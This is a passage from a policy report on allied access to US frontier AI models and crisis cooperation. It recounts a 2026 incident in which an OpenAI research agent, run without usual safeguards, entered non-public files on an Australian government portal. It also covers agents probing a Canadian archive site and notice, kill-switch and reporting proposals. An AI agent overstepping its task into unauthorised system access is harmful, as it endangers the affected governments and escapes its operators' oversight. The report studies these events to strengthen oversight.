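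In June, difficulty checking users' nationality led Anthropic to shut off access for everyone. Separate accounts for government users would help, because a company that has verified allied officials in advance can easily follow an order that exempts them. Without an exemption, those officials would lose access like other foreign users.

A notice period might force a company to keep running a dangerous model, such as one that has started attacking other systems. A serious fault should therefore be grounds for immediate suspension. To prevent abuse of this exception, the company could promise to explain the fault within 72 hours and provide a substitute within two weeks.

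A contract usually can't make a developer pay damages for obeying a government order to cut off access, but it can specify in advance who pays for a substitute model. If the developer pays, it has a reason to choose a good substitute and to argue for its allied customers while officials are drafting the order.

Governments can also plan together for losing access to a model. In its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the European Commission promised to produce a blueprint for access by the end of that year, including steps the EU would take if a company or foreign authority withdrew a model. The blueprint will be guidance and place no new duties on companies. It would encourage them to tell the EU early about planned access programmes, and encourage organisations with access to share what they learn. The Commission is also considering joint purchasing, which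 could give small member states better terms than they could negotiate alone.

### A standing permission

Only the home government can promise that an order won't cut off its allies. The United States has made a similar promise for military goods under AUKUS, its security partnership with Australia and the UK. American companies normally need a State Department licence to export military goods or technical data. Since 1 September 2024, they have been able to send many of these to approved recipients in Australia and the UK without applying each time.

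Congress allowed the exemption on the condition that both partners had export controls comparable to American ones. The State Department confirmed in August 2024 that they did, after Australia had tightened its law. The exemption applies only if the goods stay within the three countries, the sender and recipient are both registered or approved, and the sender keeps records. Technologies on the State Department's exclusion list, including missile technology under international controls, still need a licence.

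The Commerce Department could write a similar rule for AI. Approved users might include allied cyber agencies, testing institutes and the operators of hospitals and power grids. They would use approved systems in their own countries to access hosted models for defence or testing. The rule could exclude model weights and let only the testing institutes use versions without safeguards. In return, the allies would have to protect the models and punish anyone who passed them on. These users would then keep their access under a government order like the one in June, unless officials also suspended the rule.

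The AUKUS exemption permits companies to export but doesn't oblige them to, so a similar rule for AI would not have forced Anthropic to give Mythos 5.1 to AISI. A company could still withhold a model if the White House informally asked it to. The State Department can suspend its arms rules for reasons of security or foreign policy, and Commerce would probably want the same power over AI. An ally should ask for written reasons and a short time limit for any suspension.

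AUKUS also covers only two allies. Canada has its own, older exemption for many military goods, but New Zealand, Japan and most of Europe have nothing as broad. A rule for AI could first cover countries whose institutes already test models, with published conditions for adding others.

The AUKUS exemption came into force three years after the partnership began. Several generations of AI models could appear in that time, so an AI rule should cover types of users and uses instead of naming particular models.

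## What does an ally need from a company in a crisis?

A right to keep using a model is of limited help to a government that doesn't know someone has broken into its systems. In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally opened non-public files on an Australian government portal, and OpenAI took almost three months to tell the government. The harm was small, but in November a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case in the Australian parliament, and they show in unusual detail how a company's warning reaches an ally.

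### The Australian case

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and had not given it a public model's usual safeguards. The agent got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which belongs to Services Australia, the agency responsible for national health insurance. The dates in this table are in Australian time, and most come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

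| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens non-public files | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after reviewing billions of past agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
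| 15 September | Services Australia confirms that the weakness is real | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises to a parliamentary inquiry | 109 |
| 10 November | The government announces plans for mandatory reporting | 144 |

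The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* dates the intrusion to 18 June, San Francisco time, when it was already 19 June in Australia. Counting from 18 June to the Australian date of the email gives 84 days, but the gap is 83 days when both dates use the same country's calendar.

It took 92 days for the Prime Minister's office to learn what OpenAI's agent had done. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice and at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia. The government then took about nine days to pass the message from an inbox to the people in charge.

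OpenAI said in its email that it had no evidence the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Albanese later called the effect on privacy minor. The month of silence still mattered, because OpenAI knew of a weakness in Services Australia's portal that the agency was unaware of, and anyone else who found it could have used it.

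OpenAI had contacts at the top of the Australian government. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met Sam Altman in early September, about a week before the email. It isn't public whether Altman knew of the incident by then. If he did not, OpenAI's security team had failed to tell him about an intrusion into a foreign government's system.

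Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the October hearing that the company's response was "not good enough". According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said staff had seen the incident as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He promised that OpenAI would notify affected parties even before it fully understood an incident, give them regular updates, and review its agents' tests back to November 2025.

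Kwon added that OpenAI had begun monitoring models in real time during training, which had let it alert the state of New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours. But Vedomosti's *Кабмин Канады подвергся кибератаке с использованием ИИ* (2026), citing the Australian broadcaster ABC, dates an intrusion into a New South Wales parks service application to June and OpenAI's notice to 1 October. If, as seems likely, these are the same incident, the 48 hours began when OpenAI found the intrusion, three months after it happened. Monitoring that began after June could not have detected it in real time.

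### What Australia asked for

The Australian government commissioned a rapid review in September and published its 18 recommendations on 10 November, but not its findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes several of the recommendations. One is to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving agents. Another is to explore protection for companies that report incidents and near misses, similar to Australia's existing "limited use" rules, which restrict how agencies can use what a company tells them about a cyber incident. A third is to consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm.

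The government accepted all 18. It also plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" or refusing independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Australia's AI Safety Institute would run the checks. The government expects to put a bill to parliament in 2027 and has not defined "rapidly" in hours or days. Kwon supported mandatory disclosure because it would set clear expectations.

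OpenAI is unlikely to face a penalty for the June incident itself. The Australian Federal Police said it had received no formal report of a crime and had opened no investigation. Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the incident would have breached the proposed laws.

### The Canadian case

The evidence from Canada is weaker. On 30 September Transluce, the research group that later became one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators, reported that AI agents had tried to get into the website of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. The attempts failed. Transluce thought the agents' tactics resembled earlier activity it had attributed to OpenAI, but it did not confidently attribute these attempts to the company (BNN Bloomberg, *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says*, 2026).

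Transluce told the Canadian government two days before it published its findings, 111 days after the second attempt. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security found no sign that anyone had compromised government systems. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had given Canadian officials an initial briefing.

There is reasonably good evidence that the attempts happened, but OpenAI's part in them is less well established. The Canadian government was in some ways worse off than the Australian government, because it learned of the attempts from an outside researcher and still did not know whose agents had made them.

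A more damaging Canadian incident in November had a different cause. Attackers whom the government has not identified, apparently using AI tools, breached an online system for export permits. The breach affected 4,600 people or organisations and 125,000 documents, according to BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada’s military export system, government says*. No developer has a duty to admit responsibility for an attack like that, but a government might need a developer's help in such an emergency.

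### A person to call and a deadline

Most basically, Australia lacked a contact whom OpenAI could phone. No one read OpenAI's email for more than 35 hours. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said in November that the time between discovering a weakness and exploiting it had shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours. By that estimate, an attacker who had found the weakness when OpenAI sent its email could have used it before anyone in Canberra read it.

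Both sides therefore need a named contact who is available at any hour. The government's contact should be able to wake a minister and the operator of the affected system, and the company's contact should be able to reach the engineers who ran the agent. Each contact needs a deputy, because people change jobs and take holidays. Each side also needs a way to confirm that a caller is genuine, since an attacker could use a fake warning from "OpenAI" to trick an agency into opening its systems.

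Second, an ally needs notice within a fixed time. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learnt "it is better to inform, even with partial information". A two-stage notice would put that into practice. Within 24 hours of having good reason to suspect an intrusion, the company would tell the affected organisation and the national cyber agency which system was involved, when the suspected intrusion happened and whom to call. Within 72 hours, it would send a fuller account that included what it still didn't know.

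Some of these early notices will be wrong, but each specifies one system and one date, so the recipient can check its own records and stand down if it finds nothing.

If a reporting deadline starts only when a company discovers an incident, a company that doesn't look for incidents never has to report them. Even immediate notice on 12 August would have left Australia uninformed for the previous 54 days. The deadline works only if companies must also monitor agents while they run and review the records of older runs. OpenAI now says it does both. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts after the attack on Hugging Face and told the inquiry it had found no intrusions into Australian government sites.

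### Records, explanations and a way to stop the agent

OpenAI could find the Australian intrusion in August only because it had kept records of what its agents did in June. As soon as a company suspects an incident, before anyone has decided whether it is serious, it should preserve the agent's instructions, actions and written reasoning, the model version and the network traffic. The ally has to keep its own records. An agency that deleted its server logs after 60 days would have had nothing from 19 June to compare with OpenAI's account when the email arrived.

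These records let the ally check the company's most reassuring claims. "We found no evidence that the agent read patient files" could mean that the agent read none, or that the company's records were too incomplete to show whether it had. An investigator with both sets of logs can usually tell which.

The ally also needs help from company staff who understand the system and can explain its logs. Services Australia's specialists could confirm the weakness in their own portal, but only OpenAI could tell them what it had asked the agent to do, which limits the agent had ignored and whether other agents were doing the same thing elsewhere. Those answers affect what a government does next. For example, if the agent was looking for health statistics, officials should check other health agencies. The agent had already tried the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed.

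The company should put engineers on the call as well as lawyers and press officers. It should decide in advance what the engineers may say without clearance, because a team that needs approval for each answer will be little use if the call comes in the middle of the night.

In June, the agent had finished long before anybody knew about it. During a live intrusion, an ally would want to call the company and have someone stop the agent. The Canadian case suggests that the ally would first have to ask whether the agent belongs to the company. Developers could answer faster if they kept a list of the network addresses their agents use and checked it against an ally's logs on request.

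The person on duty needs permission to stop a run without waiting for the chief executive. Stopping an agent may destroy evidence or ruin an expensive training run, so it helps to agree beforehand on what would trigger a stop. A company might agree, for instance, to disconnect an agent from the internet within 15 minutes of confirming that it is inside a government system, and to save its records before shutting it down. A foreign government that could halt training whenever it liked might use that power in a trade dispute, so the decision should stay with the company, though the company would have to explain any refusal.

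### A common account of the facts

The tabled messages show that Australian government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the incident before the government was ready. OpenAI had reason to stress that the agent had taken no personal information, while it suited ministers to dwell more on the company's delay than on the unread messages in their own inbox. Published accounts still differ on how many government systems the agent reached.

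It would help if the company and the government kept a shared timeline, giving the source of each claim and marking it as confirmed, suspected or unknown. In the Canadian case, "agents tried to enter the site on 28 May" would be marked as confirmed and "the agents were OpenAI's" as suspected. If the two disagree, the timeline should record both versions.

In a crisis, a company and an allied government would do better to give each other a few hours' warning before publishing than to agree on a message for the press. Both should stay free to publish, because a company that could veto a government's announcement might use that power to protect its share price, and a government might ask a company to keep quiet about old software that the government should have replaced.

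### Continued service for defenders

Finally, an ally whose defenders use the company's model needs to keep access to it during an attack and the recovery. In the autumn of 2026, Canada, the British welfare and pensions department and the European Commission all reported attacks that involved AI tools. The Commission first detected its attack on 22 October and had restored most of the affected applications by 19 November, according to ETV Bharat's *Canadian Government Detects Suspected AI-Assisted Cyberattack, Warns Some Services May Go Offline* (2026). An agency that relies on a model to find and repair weaknesses would need it throughout a four-week recovery like that one.

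The Australian government is sceptical that its agencies need such models. In an official advisory quoted in iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, it tells them that they can stay protected without the most advanced models and should concentrate on security basics they have long neglected. This is sound advice for most ministries but less convincing for a national cyber agency, which has to find weaknesses across thousands of systems. In October, international researchers used AI to find flaws in a widely used programming language that led Australia to take several government websites offline for urgent repairs. The few bodies that have built a model into their emergency work therefore seriously need continued service.

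A continuity commitment can also conflict with the need to stop a misbehaving system. If a company's agents break out during training, the safest response may be to pause every copy of the model, including those that defenders use. A company can reduce this conflict by running defenders' copies on separate machines with limited tools, so that it can shut down one group without the other. Before a crisis, an ally should ask about this arrangement and about what notice and substitutes the commitment would cover.

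### Would existing rules have required notice?

Several laws and codes already require developers to report incidents. They differ in what counts as an incident, how long the company has to report it and who receives the report. The last column shows when each deadline would have expired if it had applied to the Australian case and OpenAI had discovered the intrusion on 12 August.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Latest date in this case |
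|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A serious incident, such as a death, serious damage to property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No fixed date |
| EU code of practice | The same, with a separate category for serious cyber breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cyber breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 17 August, as a cyber breach |
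| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", mostly involving death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the urgent cases | 27 August |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | 72 hours | A state office in the Department of Financial Services | 15 August, had the law been in force |
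| US agencies' guidance of October 2026 | An agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take | None that binds a company | Government, as a recommended step | None |

None of these rules would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. If one had applied and had named Australia as a recipient, the government would have known much sooner, because all the fixed deadlines expired at least two weeks before OpenAI's email of 10 September.

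California's law comes closest to applying, because OpenAI is based there and the law was in force. It covers loss of control over a model only if that causes death or bodily injury, and the Medicare incident injured nobody. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. No public evidence shows that the agent did this. Even if the incident had been reportable, the report would normally have gone to the state's emergency office, which may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but the law doesn't mention foreign governments.

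The 24-hour rule is a partial exception. It requires a company to disclose an imminent danger to life to an appropriate authority with jurisdiction, and does not expressly limit this to American authorities. If an agent were interfering with an Australian hospital, a company could reasonably read the rule as covering a call to the Australian police. The rule would not cover an intrusion into a statistics portal, which does not put lives in imminent danger.

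New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it could not have applied in August. It has the shortest general reporting deadline of the American laws, but the report goes to New York, and a similar incident in 2027 might still be too minor to require one.

The European rules cover a broader range of cyber incidents, and OpenAI has signed the code. But the agent ran on an unreleased model, which the Act may not cover. It is also doubtful that an intrusion that involved no personal data, in a country outside the EU, counts as serious. Any report would have gone to the AI Office. The Act lets European authorities exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality arrangement with them. Australia could get such reports second-hand if it negotiated an arrangement of this kind.

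The trigger in the American guidance fits the case well, because the agent did something nobody had told it to do. But the guidance came out after the event, and companies can ignore it. It also recommends telling government but does not entitle an ally to be told.

These rules mostly protect people in the jurisdiction that made them, so an affected country usually has to write its own. Australia's planned law could require developers to notify the system's owner and the national cyber agency of any unauthorised access to a system in Australia, however minor the harm. With a 24-hour deadline, OpenAI would have had to notify both by 13 August, four weeks before it sent the email.

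Such a broad trigger could produce very many reports, and a company that fears prosecution may give as little detail as it can. The review's proposed protection for people who report would help with the lack of detail. According to HeadTopics, the government expects to give companies some protection from penalties if they report on time. That protection should cover only the report, not the intrusion itself, or a company could avoid penalties by reporting promptly, however careless it had been.

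### Preparing before a crisis

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would handle an emergency talk through an invented one while an organiser feeds them new information. They don't touch any real systems, so an exercise takes little more than an afternoon. Cyber Daily reports that the Five Eyes cyber agencies' advice on frontier AI this summer included testing response plans and training teams. NCSC New Zealand's *How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI* also tells organisations to review their plans for handling incidents and keeping services running. Both sets of advice are mainly about attacks from outside, but an exercise with a developer should also cover accidents the developer causes.

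One exercise could follow the Australian case closely. At the start, a company finds a two-month-old record showing its agent inside a government portal, and must decide whom to call, if anyone. An hour later, the government learns that a journalist has the story. Then an engineer reports that a second agent may be active in another country. The organiser times how long each fact takes to reach the portal's operator, the national cyber agency and a minister.

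An even simpler test would have found Australia's main weakness, which was that a message sent to the agreed address in September would have taken about nine days to reach a senior official. OpenAI could have sent a harmless message there at 2.42 one morning and asked the government to report when a senior official had read it.

People learn from exercises what they need to agree on, and a written agreement means they don't have to rely on memory. The agreement could list, in a few pages, the contacts, the deadlines, the records each side will keep, the events that would make the company stop an agent, and the warning each side will give before publishing. The company's lawyers could check beforehand which technical details its staff may give a foreign official, because export rules are hard to interpret quickly. OpenAI is setting up a taskforce in Australia to study how to manage the risks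 of more capable AI, and that taskforce would be an obvious place to begin work on such an agreement.

The agreement would be voluntary, but it could be signed before the bill in 2027. Marles has described engagement with frontier companies as one of the review's central recommendations. If a company refused to sign even a list of telephone numbers, the government could use that refusal as evidence for making the list compulsory.

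Small countries will struggle to arrange this with every developer. Chatham House has proposed a crisis network of middle powers, countries that have some international influence but lack the United States' or China's position in AI. Such a network could keep one set of contacts at each company, run joint exercises and pass a warning from any member to the rest.

The events of 2026 give a rough idea of how much time this could save. Agents probed the Canadian archives in late May and early June, and OpenAI's agent entered the Australian portal ten days after the second attempt. Australia received OpenAI's email on 10 September, and Canada heard from Transluce on 28 September. If Australia had passed a warning to the network as soon as the email arrived, Canadian officials could have started searching their logs 18 days earlier. Given the delays inside the Australian government, the gain would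 have been closer to nine days.

Canadian officials learned of the Medicare incident only around the time the public did. Their department told Global News in a statement that it was following developments closely (*Canada watching OpenAI’s Australia hack ‘closely,’ officials say*, 2026).

A network also increases the risk of leaks with each member it adds, and a leaked warning could help an attacker exploit a weakness that hasn't been repaired. Members could begin by sharing only what another government needs to search its own records, such as dates, network addresses and the kind of site the agent visited. The Five Eyes already share warnings like this, so the network would add least for Britain and Australia and most for countries outside that partnership. Unlike the Five Eyes, it would not include the United States, which matters if the American government asks a company to keep quiet.

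### When the home government forbids it

Suppose a developer finds that its agent has entered the booking system of an Australian hospital group. Before the developer can alert anyone in Australia, US officials order it to tell nobody for three weeks. The officials may want to fix the same weakness in American hospitals first, or they may be investigating whether a hostile state tampered with the agent.

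Either reason could justify a short delay in telling the public, but neither is a good reason to leave the hospital group uninformed, because its system has already failed and the next intruder may want to do harm. If the group isn't told, it may also delete logs that American investigators need. The US government might still give the order, and the company would probably obey, as Anthropic did with the export directive in June.

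The table shows which parts of each promise would still hold under that order, and under one that cuts off the ally's use of the company's models.

| Promise | If the order is to stay silent | If the order is to cut off service |
|---|---|---|
| A named contact at any hour | Survives, though the contact may be unable to discuss the incident | Survives |
| Notice within a fixed time | Fails until the order ends or officials allow an exception | Survives, unless the order is secret |
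| Preserved records | Survives | Survives |
| Staff who can explain the system | Fails for this incident | Partly survives, within export rules |
| Authority to stop the agent | Survives | Survives |
| A common account of the facts | Fails, though the company can still refuse to say anything false | Survives |
| Continued service | Survives | Fails, apart from results the ally has copied and substitutes the order doesn't cover |

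The company is most likely to keep promises that don't require it to talk to the ally. It can stop the agent, save the evidence and ask the US government for permission to warn the hospitals. An ally should get these promises in writing, along with a promise to disclose everything on the first day the law allows.

A company could also send each ally a monthly statement that it knows of no unreported incident affecting that country. If a secret order barred it from disclosing an incident, it would omit the statement rather than lie. Some American technology firms have published similar statements about secret demands for users' data. The method is fragile, because officials might treat the omission as a forbidden disclosure, and an employee who forgot to send the statement could cause a false alarm. A missing statement also wouldn't show the ally where to look. The method is probably worth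 using only to give the ally a reason to call Washington and ask.

If Australia's planned law required notice within a day and an American order forbade it, a company would have to break one of them. A company with most of its staff and assets in the United States will usually obey the American order. The Australian duty could still help, because it would give the company a concrete reason to ask for an exception to the order. A sensible law would reduce the penalty for a company that asked promptly and gave notice as soon as it could.

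The most reliable remedy is a promise between governments. When the US government forbids a company to warn an ally about an intrusion into that ally's systems, it can still give the warning itself. It could agree to do so within a set time, perhaps 48 hours, using secure channels and leaving out anything that would expose an investigation. The Five Eyes would be a natural place to make this promise. American agencies have a reason to want it, since they would expect the same from the British government if a British company's agent broke into an American hospital.

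If a company is ordered to cut off service to an ally, a promise between governments would help only if it exempted the ally's defenders from the order. A standing permission could do this. Without one, the ally would have only the copies and substitutes it had already prepared. Ukraine faced a similar problem when its army depended on Starlink, a satellite service that a private American company controls.

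An American order to a company also can't restrict what an ally does with its own logs. If Canada finds traces of an unfamiliar agent in its logs, it can tell Australia what to search for, even if the developer isn't allowed to.

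## What do nuclear, banking, telecoms, software and satellite precedents show?

Governments depend on several systems they do not control, including Starlink. Four older arrangements, covering nuclear weapons, banks, telecoms equipment and software flaws, have lasted long enough to show how such dependence goes wrong and how people responded.

### Nuclear secrets

Britain and the United States worked together on the atomic bomb during the Second World War. In August 1943 Churchill and Roosevelt secretly signed the Quebec Agreement, which promised a full exchange of ideas between British and American scientists working on the same parts of the project. It allowed more limited sharing about large plants, depending on what the project needed. Each government also promised not to use the bomb against anyone else, or tell anyone else about it, without the other's consent. According to the British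 Academy's *Chronology*, the first of 19 British scientists arrived that December at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb.

The partnership broke down soon after the war. In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Britain then wanted help with a reactor to make plutonium. Arneson, the State Department's adviser on atomic energy, recounts in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* that Truman thought the phrase covered only basic science. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, thought the United States owed Britain more because Britain had given up its own wartime work to join the American project.

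Congress ended the argument in August 1946 with the McMahon Act. The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), as the law was formally titled, barred sharing information with other nations about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Anyone who passed on restricted data to benefit a foreign nation could go to prison for 20 years, and anyone who did so to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The act did not exempt Britain, which had helped build the bomb. Few members of Congress knew about the wartime agreements, because Roosevelt and Churchill had kept them secret.

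Britain tested its own atomic bomb in October 1952 and a megaton-range hydrogen bomb in November 1957. President Eisenhower had agreed in October 1957, shortly after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, to seek a change in the law. Congress amended the Act in June 1958, and the two governments signed their Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July.

#### Does exclusion drive allies to build their own?

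A British cabinet committee approved the plutonium reactor in December 1945, eight months before the McMahon Act, so the dates don't support the simple explanation that the Act caused the British bomb. The formal decision to develop a weapon came in January 1947, but *What's the Context?* (2022), an essay on the British government's History of Government site, describes it as confirming what many people had assumed since Hiroshima. Ministers also worried about the Soviet Union, had no NATO guarantee, and wanted Britain to be independent.

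The McMahon Act, which shut Britain out of the American nuclear programme, probably made the British programme slower and more expensive. In October 1946 two ministers argued that Britain could not afford a single uranium plant, which would cost £30–40 million over five years. The Act also removed the main alternative to a British bomb, which was relying on a shared programme. But it shut out Canada too, and Canada did not build a bomb. An excluded ally also needs the money, the skills and a strong enough sense of danger before it will build its own.

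There is better evidence that the United States helped allies once they had built weapons. The 1958 amendment, in the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data*, allows exchanges of weapons data only with a nation that "has made substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. Britain was then the only ally that qualified. France tested a bomb in 1960, and *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help* (Burr, 2011) documents the help the United States later gave it. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France* reports that the political scientist Richard Ullman argued this help broke the 1958 law, a claim the White House denied.

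A rule like that gives an ally a reason to build nuclear weapons and then keep them. In 1966 British ministers discussed whether American cooperation would end if Britain gave up its nuclear weapons.

#### Bargaining over uranium

Before 1958 Britain tried to bargain with raw materials. Under an interim arrangement of July 1946 it received half of new uranium ore, and by late 1947 it held about 3,200 tons while the American programme was running short. In January 1948 Britain agreed to let the United States have all the ore from the Belgian Congo for two years and to run down its own stockpile. It also gave up its say over American use of the bomb. In return, the United States agreed to exchange information in nine areas.

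Under Secretary of State Lovett told a congressional committee that the information terms seemed "heavily loaded in our favor" (*Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, 1948). Arneson later acknowledged that the United States had shared less than Britain wanted, and blamed the McMahon Act. Britain had given up something valuable in return for cooperation that American officials had little legal power to provide.

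The 1958 agreement has been much more durable, because it rests on a change in the law and both countries gain from it. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024), it covers atomic weapons, naval propulsion and work against nuclear threats, and the two governments have amended it ten times. The latest amendment removed the end date for transfers of nuclear materials and equipment (IPFM, *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement*, 2024).

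Even so, Britain remained dependent. In 1962 the United States cancelled Skybolt, a missile Britain had planned to buy. Edward Heath, then a minister, said the episode had shown the public how much Britain relied on the United States. The defence minister said Britain could not afford to develop a backup system from scratch. Britain bought American Polaris missiles instead, with the right to withdraw them from NATO if its supreme interests required it.

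#### What carries over to AI

An ally that trades something for access to AI models should avoid the mistakes Britain made in 1945 and 1948. The promise of "full and effective cooperation" failed because the signatories had never agreed what it covered, and the "timely access" that the Five Country ministers promised in 2026 is just as vague. A country with influence over the chip supply chain should find out whether the officials it negotiates with can legally deliver what they offer. If they can't, it needs an act of Congress, as Britain did in 1958 and again for the AUKUS exemption.

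The 1958 amendment also suggests that skilled partners get better terms. An ally can benefit from this without having a frontier model. AISI's testing gives American companies and agencies something they want, and a country with unusual expertise in biology or industrial control systems could do the same.

The comparison is weaker in other ways. In 1946 governments held the secrets, so no company could decide on its own to brief London. British scientists came home from Los Alamos knowing a great deal about how to build a bomb, whereas an official who uses a hosted model learns very little about how to train one. Britain's wartime knowledge was still useful when cooperation resumed after 12 years, but an ally shut out of AI for 12 months could miss several generations of models.

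Leaks also worried American officials in both periods. In 1950 Klaus Fuchs, a scientist who had worked on the bomb and then moved to the British programme, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union, which gave the Americans good reason to distrust British security. But American security had also failed to catch Fuchs when he passed on secrets from inside the joint project in the United States, and cutting off an ally after the war could not undo that leak.

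### Banking supervisors

A bank that operates in several countries has a home supervisor, which oversees the whole group, and host supervisors, which oversee the parts in their own countries. A host supervisor can see that a local branch looks healthy without knowing that the parent company is about to fail. The home supervisor may not know about losses at a branch abroad.

Central bank governors from ten leading economies created the Basel Committee after a series of bank failures in 1974. The following year they agreed on principles, now known as the Concordat, for dividing responsibility for supervising banks' foreign operations. The Committee revised the principles in 1983 and added a supplement on exchanging information across borders in 1990. Supervisors shared confidential information, such as a bank's financial condition and concerns about its managers.

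The Basel Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) describes the Concordat, which was not a treaty, as recommended guidelines that members had promised to work towards with whatever means they had. That was enough when a bank had one clear home country and a capable supervisor there.

#### The collapse of BCCI

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) operated in about 70 countries. Its holding company was in Luxembourg, its two main banking companies were in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and its managers ran much of the business from London. Luxembourg was formally responsible for the group, but nearly all of the business took place elsewhere, and the small Luxembourg authority could not supervise it properly.

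Until 1987 BCCI also used different auditors for its two main banking companies, so neither firm examined all the accounts. Managers could hide bad loans by moving them between companies and inventing transactions. In the late 1980s, supervisors from several countries formed a group to compare what they knew. That helped, but they still relied largely on accounts the bank had falsified, and no single supervisor had both the duty and the means to investigate all of BCCI.

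BCCI's auditors reported huge fraud to the Bank of England in June 1991, and supervisors in several countries closed BCCI on 5 July. Depositors around the world lost access to their money. In 1992 Lord Justice Bingham's official British inquiry found that the Bank of England had received warnings earlier and should have pursued them more vigorously. So the failure was partly that the Bank of England did too little with information it already had.

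#### The 1992 standards

The Basel Committee responded with four minimum standards in July 1992:

- A capable home supervisor should oversee every international banking group as a whole.
- Both the home and the host supervisor should agree before a bank opens in another country.
- The home supervisor should have the right to collect information from the bank's foreign offices.
- A host that finds any of these standards unmet may restrict the bank or refuse to let it open.

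The last standard gave host countries much more influence. Under the earlier guidelines, a host that doubted a bank's home supervisor could complain or ask for information. Under the new standard, the host had the Committee's backing to keep the bank out, which gave banks and their home countries a reason to improve supervision.

*Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), an article in a George Washington University law journal, argued that the new rules did not significantly improve international regulation, would be hard to implement and left gaps that banks could use to avoid supervision. This criticism was reasonable, because the standards still relied on each country to apply them. Some countries' secrecy laws also still stopped home supervisors from examining foreign branches, a problem the Committee returned to in 1996.

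#### One body that sees the whole company

The BCCI case shows why an ally should ask who examines an AI developer as a whole. AISI may test a model's cyber abilities, METR may look at one training run and another ally may investigate one incident. Each can do good work without anyone noticing that the same weakness caused the problems all three found. Allies would learn more if one body in the developer's home country could see its tests, internal use and incidents together, and had permission to share its findings with foreign counterparts.

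CAISI depends on voluntary agreements and cannot inspect an AI company the way a supervisor can inspect a bank. Banking supervisors also have decades of practice in comparing measures such as capital and bad loans, while AI evaluators are still working out how to make their results comparable.

The power to refuse entry would also protect an ally less well in AI than it does in banking. If a host country keeps out a badly supervised bank, the bank can't easily take deposits there. If Japan barred its ministries from using an American model, that would put commercial pressure on the developer, but an attacker in another country could still use the model against Japanese hospitals.

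### Huawei's equipment in Britain

Huawei, a Chinese company, supplied a large share of the equipment in British telephone and broadband networks. In 2010 it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, under an agreement with the British government. Security-cleared staff there examined Huawei's source code and equipment for flaws that the Chinese government or another attacker could exploit. In 2014 the British government added an Oversight Board, chaired by a senior cyber official.

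Huawei paid for the centre and owned it through a subsidiary, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report* (2021). This was awkward because the centre's staff were looking for faults in their own employer's products. To guard against interference, the board had the accounting firm Ernst & Young check each year whether the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters. In 2020 the auditors had no major concerns, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*.

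The centre's critical findings are stronger evidence of its independence than the audit. Huawei's own subsidiary kept reporting faults that damaged Huawei's reputation.

#### What the board could assure

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) concluded that the centre had provided assurance that the risks to national security from Huawei's role in critical networks had been "sufficiently mitigated". Two years later, the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, which covers 2017–18, said the board could give "only limited assurance" of this.

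The board said its concerns had come to light because the system of checks was working properly, so the change didn't necessarily mean that Huawei's products had become worse. The centre found more causes for concern as it learned to look more closely. One difficulty was proving that the source code its staff had examined matched the code running in British networks. If it didn't, they could learn little about the equipment in use from even a perfect examination.

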